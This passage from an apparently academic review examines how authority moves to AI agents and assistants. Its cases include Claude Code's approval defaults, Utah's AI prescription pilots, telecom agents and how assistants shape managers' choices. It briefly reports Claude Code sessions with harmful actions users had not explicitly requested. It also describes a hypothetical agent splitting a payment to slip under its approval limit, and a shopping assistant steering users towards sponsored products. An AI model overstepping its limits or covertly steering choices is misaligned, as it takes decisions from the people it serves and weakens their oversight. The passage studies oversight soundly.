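People's knowledge seems to help when they direct the work. In the June report, 15% of sessions with novice users ended in success that could be verified from the logs, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users of intermediate skill or above. The report compared sessions of similar type and value, but its measure of expertise is partly circular because the classifier considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice.

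The logs don't record blame, so they cannot show whether automated approval protects people from blame for mistakes. The engineers in Vorwerck's article give some reason to think it may not protect them much. Zhou personally checks code reviews that Claude writes on his behalf before they go to colleagues, and Evan Magnussen at Garner Health does not let automated approval cover emails or Slack messages. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, verifies each action on live infrastructure because "you're still responsible for what happens". They would have less reason to make these exceptions if they expected automated approval to protect them. But Anthropic chose to feature these three customers, so other users may think differently.

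These records are the best support so far for the idea that limits matter more than accuracy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump when a more capable model came out, which suggests that users were allowing more than before. The new default then lengthened unattended work much further. But accuracy still mattered indirectly, because Anthropic changed the default after finding in tests that the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did.

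Autonomy therefore doesn't separate agents from prediction tools as clearly as their definitions suggest. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Much of the rest may come from individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some activities than in others. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports that the same programmer may want strict control over some files and light control over others.

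To know whether older findings about overrides apply to its agents, a company would have to check which actions still go to a person before they take effect. This can change without a new model or a new job description. At a firm on one of the affected plans that had not changed Claude Code's settings, programmers approved commands themselves on 13 August 2026, but not in most sessions they started the next day.

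## Organizations that have formally given AI agents authority

Anthropic changed who approves a coding agent's commands by changing a default setting. Some organizations have gone further and rewritten their rules on who may decide. Utah, for example, has set aside parts of its law so that AI systems can prescribe medicines. It is the best-documented case because the state publishes the agreements involved.

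In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time to test whether the rule needs changing. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign. For the prescribing pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's physicians.

### From approving every prescription to checking a sample

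The first agreement, which the state signed with the health technology company Doctronic in October 2025, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. The state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It allows the company to use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription". This is a decision right in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because a pharmacist can fill the prescription based on the AI's decision.

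A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up her latest prescription, and she answers its questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The software then sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The approved list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

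In a newer pilot, Nolla Health's AI app can start a treatment by prescribing creams and other topical medicines to adults with non-severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical data to choose from preapproved treatments. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

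In both pilots, physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The state's own description of the stages for new treatments, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs from the press account of Nolla:

| Stage | Doctronic's agreement | Nolla, in ASCO AI in Oncology | New treatments, in the state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | Every renewal, for the first 250 patients | Every prescription, for 100 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians |
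| Review of every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Reviewed weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week | At least 10% each month |

The state later made Doctronic's first stage stricter. Under the original terms, advance review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them wanted allergy pills. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the next stage, and the office has to approve the move.

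In Fama and Jensen's terms, the right to ratify a prescription passes to the AI after the first stage, and physicians keep only the right to monitor. How much they can monitor depends on the sample size. Suppose an AI renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are mistakes. If physicians review a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that they see none of the ten. At 10%, the chance is still about 35%. Sampling can reveal that mistakes are becoming common, but it is a poor way to catch a particular mistake before the patient takes the pills.

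Pharmacists are the main remaining check. They can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. But the state designed the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so pharmacists may not examine these renewals more closely than others.

### What the reviewing physicians thought

Organizations have given AI agents authority on paper faster than they have let them use it. Seven months into Doctronic's Utah pilot, a physician was still approving every prescription renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

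In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which covers the same data, reports that physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious. Physicians therefore disagreed with the AI in roughly 15% of all cases, slightly more often because they thought it too cautious than too ready to renew.

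These physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals, while programmers rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. One possible reason is that reviewing renewals is the physicians' task, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer's work.

High agreement does not show that the AI was right, however. The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom it did not ask about. They also worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The AI may be about as good as a typical physician at this task, or physicians may disagree a good deal about when a renewal needs more checks. The state has started an independent evaluation.

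The state uses agreement rates to decide when physicians can check less. For new treatments, the FAQ requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed "hard stops", which are cases the AI has to block or pass on, such as a pregnant patient. Doctronic's early results would fail the 95% standard if only the first physician's view counted, but would pass if either physician's approval were enough. Doctronic's own agreement makes this rate a benchmark but doesn't set a figure.

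A physician who approved everything without reading it would help a company reach 95%. Approval fatigue could therefore make advance review less useful and then lead to its end. The state also has outside auditors examine decision logs and test the systems' safeguards, which should help. It could learn more about the reviewers by planting a few faulty renewals among the real ones, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for agents in general.

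In Utah, the limits are supposed to depend on how well the AI performs, so an accurate system gains authority under the rules. These thresholds also make it harder to argue that management's limits matter more than a tool's accuracy.

Doctronic can also change how readily its AI renews prescriptions while the rules stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious referrals. The state's office has said it is in no hurry for that to happen. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received.

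The argument for accepting these risks is that patients could get their medicines more easily. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. But about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour. The state had planned to measure most of the benefits in later stages.

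### Physicians' objections and physicians' names

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that it refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that month, but it doesn't answer an objection to the later stages, in which nobody reviews renewals in advance. The letter also states that the board's role is advisory, so the physicians on it could object to the transfer of a right from their own profession but had no authority to prevent it. The board has since set up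 a working group that comments on new proposals.

A physician's name still appears on every prescription, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says puts an accountable practitioner behind each order. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, if she relied on the AI and did not deal with the patient directly. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a similar promise to the company, which holds as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract.

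Once advance review ends, the named physician may therefore neither have made the decision nor face discipline for it. Albright had to infer from Kentucky judges' behaviour that a recommendation protected them from blame, whereas Utah has put some of that protection in writing. It covers only discipline by the licensing division. Patients can still sue, and companies must insure themselves against the AI's mistakes or set money aside to pay for them.

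Federal law may also limit the authority Utah can give an AI system. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether only a licensed human physician may prescribe such drugs.

### Fifty agents and their owners

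Private companies rarely publish their rules for agents in this much detail, so most of what we know comes from interviews. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. Its main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in early 2026.

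MIT CISR sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning how much harm a wrong answer would do. One New Zealand has an example of each combination:

| Ambiguity and risk | Decision | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Which customers a marketing campaign targets | Draws up the list | Review the list before launch |
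| Low ambiguity, high risk | Upgrading a customer's plan | Acts within set limits | Set the limits and handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity, low risk | What a campaign says | Produces ideas and content | Choose what fits the brand |
| Both high | How to manage the network's power use | Analyses data and recommends | Decide |

Agents have clearly gained the right to decide only over customers' plans, where they can change an account without waiting for an employee. The company's leaders set a rule that an agent must never get a price wrong, and they use it to decide which actions still need a person. They also judged that having an employee answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. The agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, but that figure combines answers with actions, so it doesn't show how often an agent changes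 a plan.

Some authority has also moved up to executives. They now set limits in advance for all upgrades, whereas a customer service employee might once have considered each one. Every agent has a named owner in the business who answers for its results. For example, the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled accounts, while a finance specialist on the AI team looked after it day to day. The specialist may have had most of the real authority over that agent, much as the deputy had over the school timetable.

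The interviews can't settle this because MIT CISR spoke only to executives and their teams. A customer service employee might describe the same limits quite differently. One New Zealand also approved some of the material about itself, and member companies fund MIT CISR's research. The framework is advice on how to divide decisions, and the study doesn't test whether companies that follow it do better.

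The marketing examples suggest that these divisions may not last. Employees check the lists of customers for now, but the company may give the agent more autonomy as employees come to trust it. The company's marketing teams are also developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which would turn a low-risk choice of wording into a high-risk decision.

### When an agent goes beyond its limits

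An agent with access to other systems can take an action that nobody authorized, whereas a risk score can be badly wrong but takes no action itself. Some of the flagged Claude Code sessions that Anthropic reviewed included seriously harmful actions that users had not explicitly requested. Users may have clicked to approve some of these actions, in which case human review failed too.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent may pay invoices of up to €25,000, and the hinge supplier sends one for €31,000. The finance director has told the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The agent could pay €24,000 on Thursday and €7,000 on Friday. Each payment would be under the limit, but the agent would have made a decision that belonged to the purchasing manager. If the limit were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent could pay the whole sum at once. A limit enforced by the bank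 would block that single payment but not the two smaller ones. With the fraud score, the worst outcome is that a bad invoice gets a low score, and the manager still decides whether to pay it.

A company therefore needs to know what its agent is able to do as well as what it is allowed to do. Doctronic's software in Utah has hard stops to prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. At that point, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The lack of reports is reassuring about the pilot so far, but it is weak evidence about the later stages because physicians were still approving every renewal.

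The state can also take the authority back. In the pilots that start new treatments, a company must report severe harm to a patient or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The office can end any agreement at any time. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, except that the state can withdraw authority for all future prescriptions at once as well as act on a single bad one.

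### Rare exceptions or early examples?

Utah and One New Zealand are exceptions, at least on paper, to the pattern of front-line staff keeping formal authority. After the first stage of a Utah pilot, prescriptions can reach the pharmacy without a physician's approval. One New Zealand's agents can already act on customers' accounts. Organizations could transfer authority to software before agents existed, as Peru's environmental agency did when it had an algorithm assign cases, but analysts still had to do the work. An agent can also carry out its decisions, so an organization can remove people from more of the process.

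The decision rights given to AI agents so far are narrow. The Utah systems can renew a listed drug or choose an acne cream, and physicians still decide the complicated cases. These restrictions remove much of the generality that distinguishes language-model systems from prediction tools. Because each system makes one defined decision, the state can count how often physicians disagree with it, as researchers did with hiring tests and inspection lists.

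These examples also don't show how common such transfers are. Utah's pilots attracted attention because they were new, and MIT CISR chose One New Zealand because it was building its business around AI. Nearly a quarter of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed said their organization listed AI agents on a chart, but an agent can be listed there without having the right to decide anything.

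Utah is expanding its programme. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state has approved three new pilots, including Nolla's, that could eventually run without human review. The other two, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. The state asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. It is also considering permanent arrangements, one of which would license AI systems after a monitored "digital residency", much as physicians train before they practise alone.

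Utah needed formal agreements with these companies because state law restricts who may prescribe, and its AI office publishes them so that the public can see the safety standards. A telecommunications company can let an agent upgrade phone plans without such an agreement, and it has little reason to announce it. The published cases therefore probably understate how often companies give agents authority over routine decisions. We expect front-line staff to lose formal authority first where managers can reassign decisions on their own, and last where the law specifies who must decide.

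## From separate decisions to continuous involvement by AI assistants

Risk scores and Utah's prescribing systems both give an answer at a known point, so it is easy to count how often people disagree with them. A general-purpose assistant can be involved from the moment a manager starts thinking about a problem until she sends the final memo. It may find the facts, summarize them, list the options and draft the decision without ever making a distinct recommendation that she could accept or refuse.

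Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this undermines the usual measures. Most research on reliance gives a person some advice and observes what she does with it. Researchers count how often people accept the advice, or how often they abandon a different first answer to adopt it. For quantities, they can calculate the weight of advice:

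Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a manager expects to pay €2.00 per hinge, gets an AI estimate of €3.00 and settles on €2.50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Calculating this weight requires a first answer that she reached alone and one identifiable piece of advice. Both may be missing if she works with an assistant from the start.

### Choosing a supplier with an assistant

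Suppose the furniture maker's hinge supplier keeps delivering late, and the purchasing manager asks an assistant on Monday to help her find a new one. On Thursday she signs a memo that names the replacement. The assistant could have affected her choice at seven points:

| Step | What the assistant does | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Asks whether price or delivery matters more | She never thinks about spare parts |
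| Finding suppliers | Searches the web and lists 14 | A good local firm with a poor website is missing |
| Gathering facts | Collects prices and delivery records | It uses a list price that the supplier would have cut |
| Summarizing | Reduces 60 pages to one | A delivery record loses the note that it covers only small orders |
| Shortlisting | Keeps three suppliers | The only one that makes custom sizes drops out |
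| Comparing | Scores and ranks the three | The weights determine who comes first |
| Drafting | Writes the memo | The reasons for the winner are fuller than those for the others |

None of these steps has to contain an obvious mistake. Suppose one supplier scores 9 out of 10 for price and 5 for reliability, while another scores 6 and 9. The cheaper supplier wins by 7.8 to 6.9 if price counts for 70% of the total, but the more reliable one wins by 7.8 to 6.6 if price counts for 40%. An assistant that sets the weight at 70% has largely chosen the supplier, and the manager may see only the totals.

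Suppose she makes 40 such choices in a year and always signs for the supplier named in the assistant's memo. Her recorded override rate is zero. She may have suggested most of the candidates, set the weights, phoned two of each supplier's customers and told the assistant which firm to recommend. Or she may have typed a one-line request and signed without reading past the memo's first paragraph. The override rate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much she controlled the decisions.

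Counting the manager's corrections would help a little, but someone would have to decide what counts as a correction. If she asks the assistant to add a supplier in Portugal, she could be rejecting its list or just continuing the search. A high override rate can also mislead. A manager who always picks the second name on the shortlist overrides the AI's recommendation every time, but she still chooses only from the suppliers the assistant listed.

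### Evidence that the early steps matter

Researchers have studied these steps mostly in shopping. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), an AI shopping assistant asked simulated customers a question about their needs before a language model chose a product for them. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question designed to favour the sponsor. The targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. Every choice stayed within the customer's budget, so a company that checked only for that would not have noticed the problem. No real shoppers took part, so the experiment shows that a question can steer a choice, but not how often it would steer a person's.

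The brands on a language model's shortlist, and their order, may also change when someone repeats the same request, as *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out. The purchasing manager could therefore miss a good supplier that would have appeared if she had asked again. She could also choose badly from a shortlist that includes the best option. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a shortlist has two products, including the one that would suit the buyer best, but comparing them can lead her to choose the worse one.

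The order in which people read an AI summary and other information can also affect how much the summary influences them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products, including a dog leash and a camera, before and after reading an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary had more influence on people who read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and people sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more.

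If this also happens at work, a manager who reads the assistant's summary before the suppliers' quotes will give the summary more weight than one who reads the quotes first, and she may not realize it. The effect could be smaller, though, because she has more at stake than someone choosing garbage bags for an imaginary friend.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a further problem, which he calls "qualification attrition". An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI summarizes it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. Warnings and assumptions can disappear along the way even if each step is done competently. In the hinge example, "98% on time for orders under 5,000" becomes "98% on time" in the summary and "very reliable" in the memo. Hill offers this as a theory and does not measure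 how often it happens.

### The case that framing the options gives real authority

Park argues that real authority in management can go to whoever supplies the options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes a similar argument about research teams, and adds that a person's approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and actually overrule the recommendation.

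Some of this authority may go to the AI's vendor, because customers cannot undo the values trained into it. To measure the effects of that training, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop until it finds the source. In each dilemma, one option (here, stopping production) fits the values that vendors say they train into their models. Park gave each model each dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from competitors and from a financial crisis.

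The table covers the dilemmas in which a model favoured the vendor-consistent option under neutral wording:

| Model | Dilemmas | Vendor-consistent answers, neutral | Vendor-consistent answers, under pressure | Tests in which pressure reversed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training in values | 10 | 58% | 43% | 67% |
| Llama after training in values | 19 | 92% | 82% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 100% | 74% | 25% |
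| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

The experiment is better evidence that training creates strong defaults than that it stops models from responding to circumstances. Pressure lowered the share of vendor-consistent answers by 15 percentage points in the untrained version of Llama, 10 points in the trained version and 26 points in GPT-5 mini, although Claude's answers hardly changed. The last column exaggerates how much training reduced Llama's response to context, because the untrained version was close to indifferent at the start and a small shift could reverse its majority.

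Park also calculates how much a model's behaviour would have to change before its majority reversed. If p is the share of vendor-consistent answers under neutral wording and ln is the natural logarithm, the minimum change is:

½ × ln(1 ÷ [4p(1 − p)])

The minimum is zero when p is 50%, 0.51 when it is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. The trained Llama reversed its majority choice in two of the four dilemmas where the minimum was below 0.3, but in none of the nine where it was above 1. A company could use the same calculation to identify which of its assistant's defaults will be hardest to change.

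A second experiment is closer to the supplier example. Park had both versions of Llama rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight decisions, including one about where to source supplies. The share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69% in the untrained version to 28% in the trained one, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The trained model's priorities were almost as unequal as the untrained one's, so training had replaced one ordering with another instead of making the model neutral.

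A purchasing manager who gives her assistant no priorities may therefore get a shortlist based on priorities that nobody at her company chose. She could state her own, but Park did not test whether that would change these rankings. Park tested only small models, which newer systems have since overtaken. The study also included no managers, and whether a default gives the vendor real authority depends on how managers respond to it.

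Schrage and Kiron (2025), in *The Great Power Shift*, look for the new authority mainly inside the organization. They studied AI systems that compose sets of options for managers and learn from the results, and argue that power moves from the people who make decisions to those who design these systems. At one pharmaceutical company they describe, an AI began by offering alternative revenue forecasts. At first, finance managers working with the AI produced the most accurate forecasts. Later the AI did better without them and gained the authority to set the forecasts.

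The report *Winning With Intelligent Choice Architectures* (2025) describes a logistics company whose AI plans routes to save fuel and, as a side effect, gives valuable customers' deliveries a lower priority. A dispatcher choosing between the AI's routes might never learn of this trade-off. But the report also argues that people become more powerful when AI composes their options, because they see alternatives and trade-offs they would have missed.

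Both claims can be true of the same assistant. If the purchasing manager knew of three hinge suppliers and the assistant finds 14, she has more choice, but she loses some of it if the assistant then shows her only three of the 14. Schrage and Kiron's evidence does not show which effect is usually larger. They interviewed almost two dozen executives, all of whom said their organizations were at an early stage, and the IT company Tata Consultancy Services sponsored the work. The cases illustrate how authority could move, but they do not compare decisions made with and without such systems.

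### The reply that people have always framed choices

Managers have never chosen from every possible option. Pettigrew (1975), in *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process*, studied four computer purchases at a large English organization between 1957 and 1968. He found that the suppliers competing for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million had unequal access to the people with power in the firm, and that internal gatekeepers could shape the outcome. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a flying club's vote on what aircraft to have, similarly concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control what a group decides.

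In *Information Control and Influence in Emergent Buying Centers*, Dawes, Lee and Dowling studied firms that had recently bought expensive, complex technology. Control over information affected how much influence people had on the purchase, but personal factors mattered more. An assistant has no seniority or allies in the company, so it might have less influence than an employee who controlled the same information.

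Search engines are a weaker precedent, at least in their older form. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none. With a list of links, readers have to put together the arguments that a summary would combine for them. Hill accepts that analysts and advisers have long prepared decisions that others approve, and argues that AI increases the speed and volume of this work.

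The reply is persuasive about the manager but leaves out her staff. If a buyer in her department used to draw up the shortlist, the manager may have no less authority than before, but the buyer has lost some to the assistant and the people who configured it. If the manager used to find suppliers herself, she has lost that authority. A company can't tell which has happened unless it knows who used to draw up the options.

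A manager may also be better at allowing for a colleague's bias than for an AI assistant's. Theories of voting suggest why this matters. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the literature holds that whoever sets the agenda has almost complete control over people who simply vote for what they prefer, but much less over people who vote strategically. The article itself argues that agendas can influence strategic voters more than this literature assumed. Still, a manager who knows that her buyer likes large, well-known firms can ask him for a small one, but she may have no idea which suppliers her assistant tends to leave out.

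An experiment could distinguish the two views. For routine purchases, the company could randomly assign each shortlist to the buyer or the assistant, then randomly leave one qualified supplier off some of the lists. Suppose managers choose that supplier 30% of the time when it is listed, but find and choose it only 20% of the time when it is missing from the buyer's list and 5% when it is missing from the assistant's. Leaving the supplier out would then reduce its chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points with the buyer and 25 with the assistant, which would support the view that assistants have an unusual degree of control. Equal reductions would support the reply.

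Even if human buyers and AI assistants caused equal losses, that result would not show whether the same omission is repeated across companies. A buyer who overlooks a supplier affects one company, whereas a popular assistant could leave the same supplier off thousands of lists. To detect this, researchers would need to check whether companies that use the same assistant increasingly buy from the same firms.

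### Measures that could replace the override rate

One alternative is to work out who contributed each part of a decision, as Anthropic did when it divided coding decisions between users and Claude. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed method in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. A language model breaks a task into requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It then identifies who introduced each one and whether something the other party wrote prompted it.

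In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals. The AI's share was larger for detailed requirements, and in longer data analysis conversations it eventually introduced more of them than the user. In simulated conversations, the AI's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. So a manager who asks for "a better hinge supplier" probably leaves far more to the assistant than one who specifies a price, a size and a delivery date.

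Agents introduced fewer requirements than chat assistants when measured by the same method, for example 6% compared with 47% in data analysis. This suggests that a system can have more autonomy without more influence over goals. But the agent and chat conversations came from different collections, and an agent that acts without explaining itself may make choices that are never stated as requirements.

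Attribution can correct people's impressions of their own work. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI and then saw an analysis of the conversation. On average, they lowered their rating of their own contribution to carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues caution that the numbers on the screen may have swayed the participants. Even so, checking the record seems a much better way to learn how much managers decided themselves than asking them.

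Even with a record of who contributed what, people can disagree about what to do. When two evaluators used the tool to review the same student's conversations with an AI, one gave the student 0 and the other left the original score of 100 unchanged. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a trace cannot establish whether AI's influence was legitimate or who is responsible for harm. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a report for research projects that lists the human and AI contributions at each turning point and quotes the person word for word, so that readers can check it. A company could write similar reports for large contracts. Neither the tool nor such a report would reveal the supplier that the assistant never mentioned, because the conversation would contain nothing about it to attribute.

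Text similarity is easier to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a user's own draft with the final version by similarity of meaning and by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Studies of clinicians' replies have already shown that overlap with an AI's draft is hard to interpret. For a supplier memo, it could be badly misleading. The manager might reverse the decision by changing only the supplier's name, which would leave 99% of the text intact, or she might rewrite every sentence but keep the assistant's choice.

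Experiments provide the most direct evidence of influence. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers made a choice before they saw the AI's recommendation, so researchers could tell whether workers who agreed with the AI had followed it or reached the same answer alone. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with 162 people who reported medical training. After reading AI analyses of medical exam questions, participants changed about 28% of their answers, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. In about 3% of cases, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The AI's influence was therefore mostly beneficial in this study, which an override rate alone could not have shown. But the exam supplied the possible answers, so the AI could not leave one out.

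Evidence from real workplace decisions is scarcer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendations without reasons, and others saw recommendations with written reasons. The reasons made evaluators rely on the AI more, and there were signs that they led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. This supports the concern that a well-argued memo can shift a decision. However, each evaluator judged a fixed proposal, so the experiment did not measure the effect of letting the AI control the options.

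In the coding trial, an agent steered specialists towards one of two defensible analyses. This comes closer to testing how an assistant frames a choice, but the trial covered professional work rather than an ordinary management decision, and the agent did not hide any options.

A company that doesn't want to experiment with its suppliers could start by asking managers to write down their priorities and any candidates they know of before they open the assistant. It could then count how often the final choice came from a manager's own list and how often managers changed their priorities after the assistant's first reply. Writing the list would probably affect their decisions too, as the restaurant inspectors' own rankings seem to have affected theirs.

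## What people can see of how a system reached its result

A record of who contributed each part of a decision could show that the assistant, not the purchasing manager, ranked one hinge supplier first, but it wouldn't show why. The memo cites reliable deliveries, though the manager had mentioned earlier that she liked that supplier's sales representative, and her remark may have influenced the ranking more.

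Opacity can mean three things here. The manager may not know how the language model turns text into a ranking. She may not know whether the memo gives the real reasons for the ranking. And if a buyer in her department sent her the memo under his own name, she may not know that he used AI.

Prediction tools already had hidden workings. A manager who sees a fraud score of 71 usually can't tell which features of the invoice produced it. Misleading reasons were less of a problem because most of these tools gave no reasons, although some came with heatmaps or lists of influential factors. There were mild cases of undisclosed use, such as when the city did not mention algorithms to its restaurant inspectors. This is probably much more common with assistants, since many workers hide their use of them.

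### Radiologists and unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how professionals deal with tools whose workings are hidden in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months at an American teaching hospital, they watched 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had a neural-network tool that had performed about as well as radiologists in published research but gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most of the observed cases.

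The chest radiologists were looking for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, and their tool circled suspicious areas on a CT scan. When the tool circled an area they had not flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and checked older scans. In one case the tool marked three such areas, and the radiologist examined each, added two to his findings and rejected the third.

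The breast radiologists spent less than three minutes on an average case and saw over 100 patients a day. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

In the children's department, radiologists estimated bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook containing one standard image for each year of age. The tool's estimates, such as "11 years 8 months", were more precise than the radiologists' method allowed. When the radiologists disagreed with the tool, they could only look at the same X-ray and book again, and they rarely changed their minds.

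All three groups kept formal authority over the diagnosis. The chest radiologists seem to have kept real authority too, even though they often changed their conclusions, because they checked the tool's marks against other evidence. Those in the breast and children's departments kept it by mostly ignoring the tool's results. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that having a person in the loop without this kind of checking is essentially automation. That would be true of radiologists who accepted results blindly, but these two groups were closer to working without the tool.

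The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone can't explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest the difference depended on whether the tool reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had and how much else they could examine. Three departments are too few to separate these explanations. The study also lacked long-term data on patients' health, so it can't show whether ignoring the tools did harm.

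Some of the opacity came from how the hospital had set up its software. Published research showed that the bone-age algorithm could produce a map of which parts of an X-ray mattered most, but the hospital's version did not include one. *Algorithmic management in a work context* likewise treats opacity as both organizational and technical.

But people don't always ignore unexplained results. In the experiment with planted errors in mammogram ratings, even very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong ratings. These radiologists saw each rating together with the image, whereas the hospital's breast radiologists had already reached their own view and had seen years of false alarms.

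### Assumptions that nobody examines

How much people know about a tool also depends on whether they try to find out. Anthony (2018), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, observes that complex tools contain assumptions that workers would once have made themselves. One essay uses two years of ethnographic research in an investment bank to compare how groups validated their tools' outputs without a physical mechanism to check them against. Unlike a radiologist, who can compare a mark with the tissue on the scan, a banker who values a company has nothing similar to look at.

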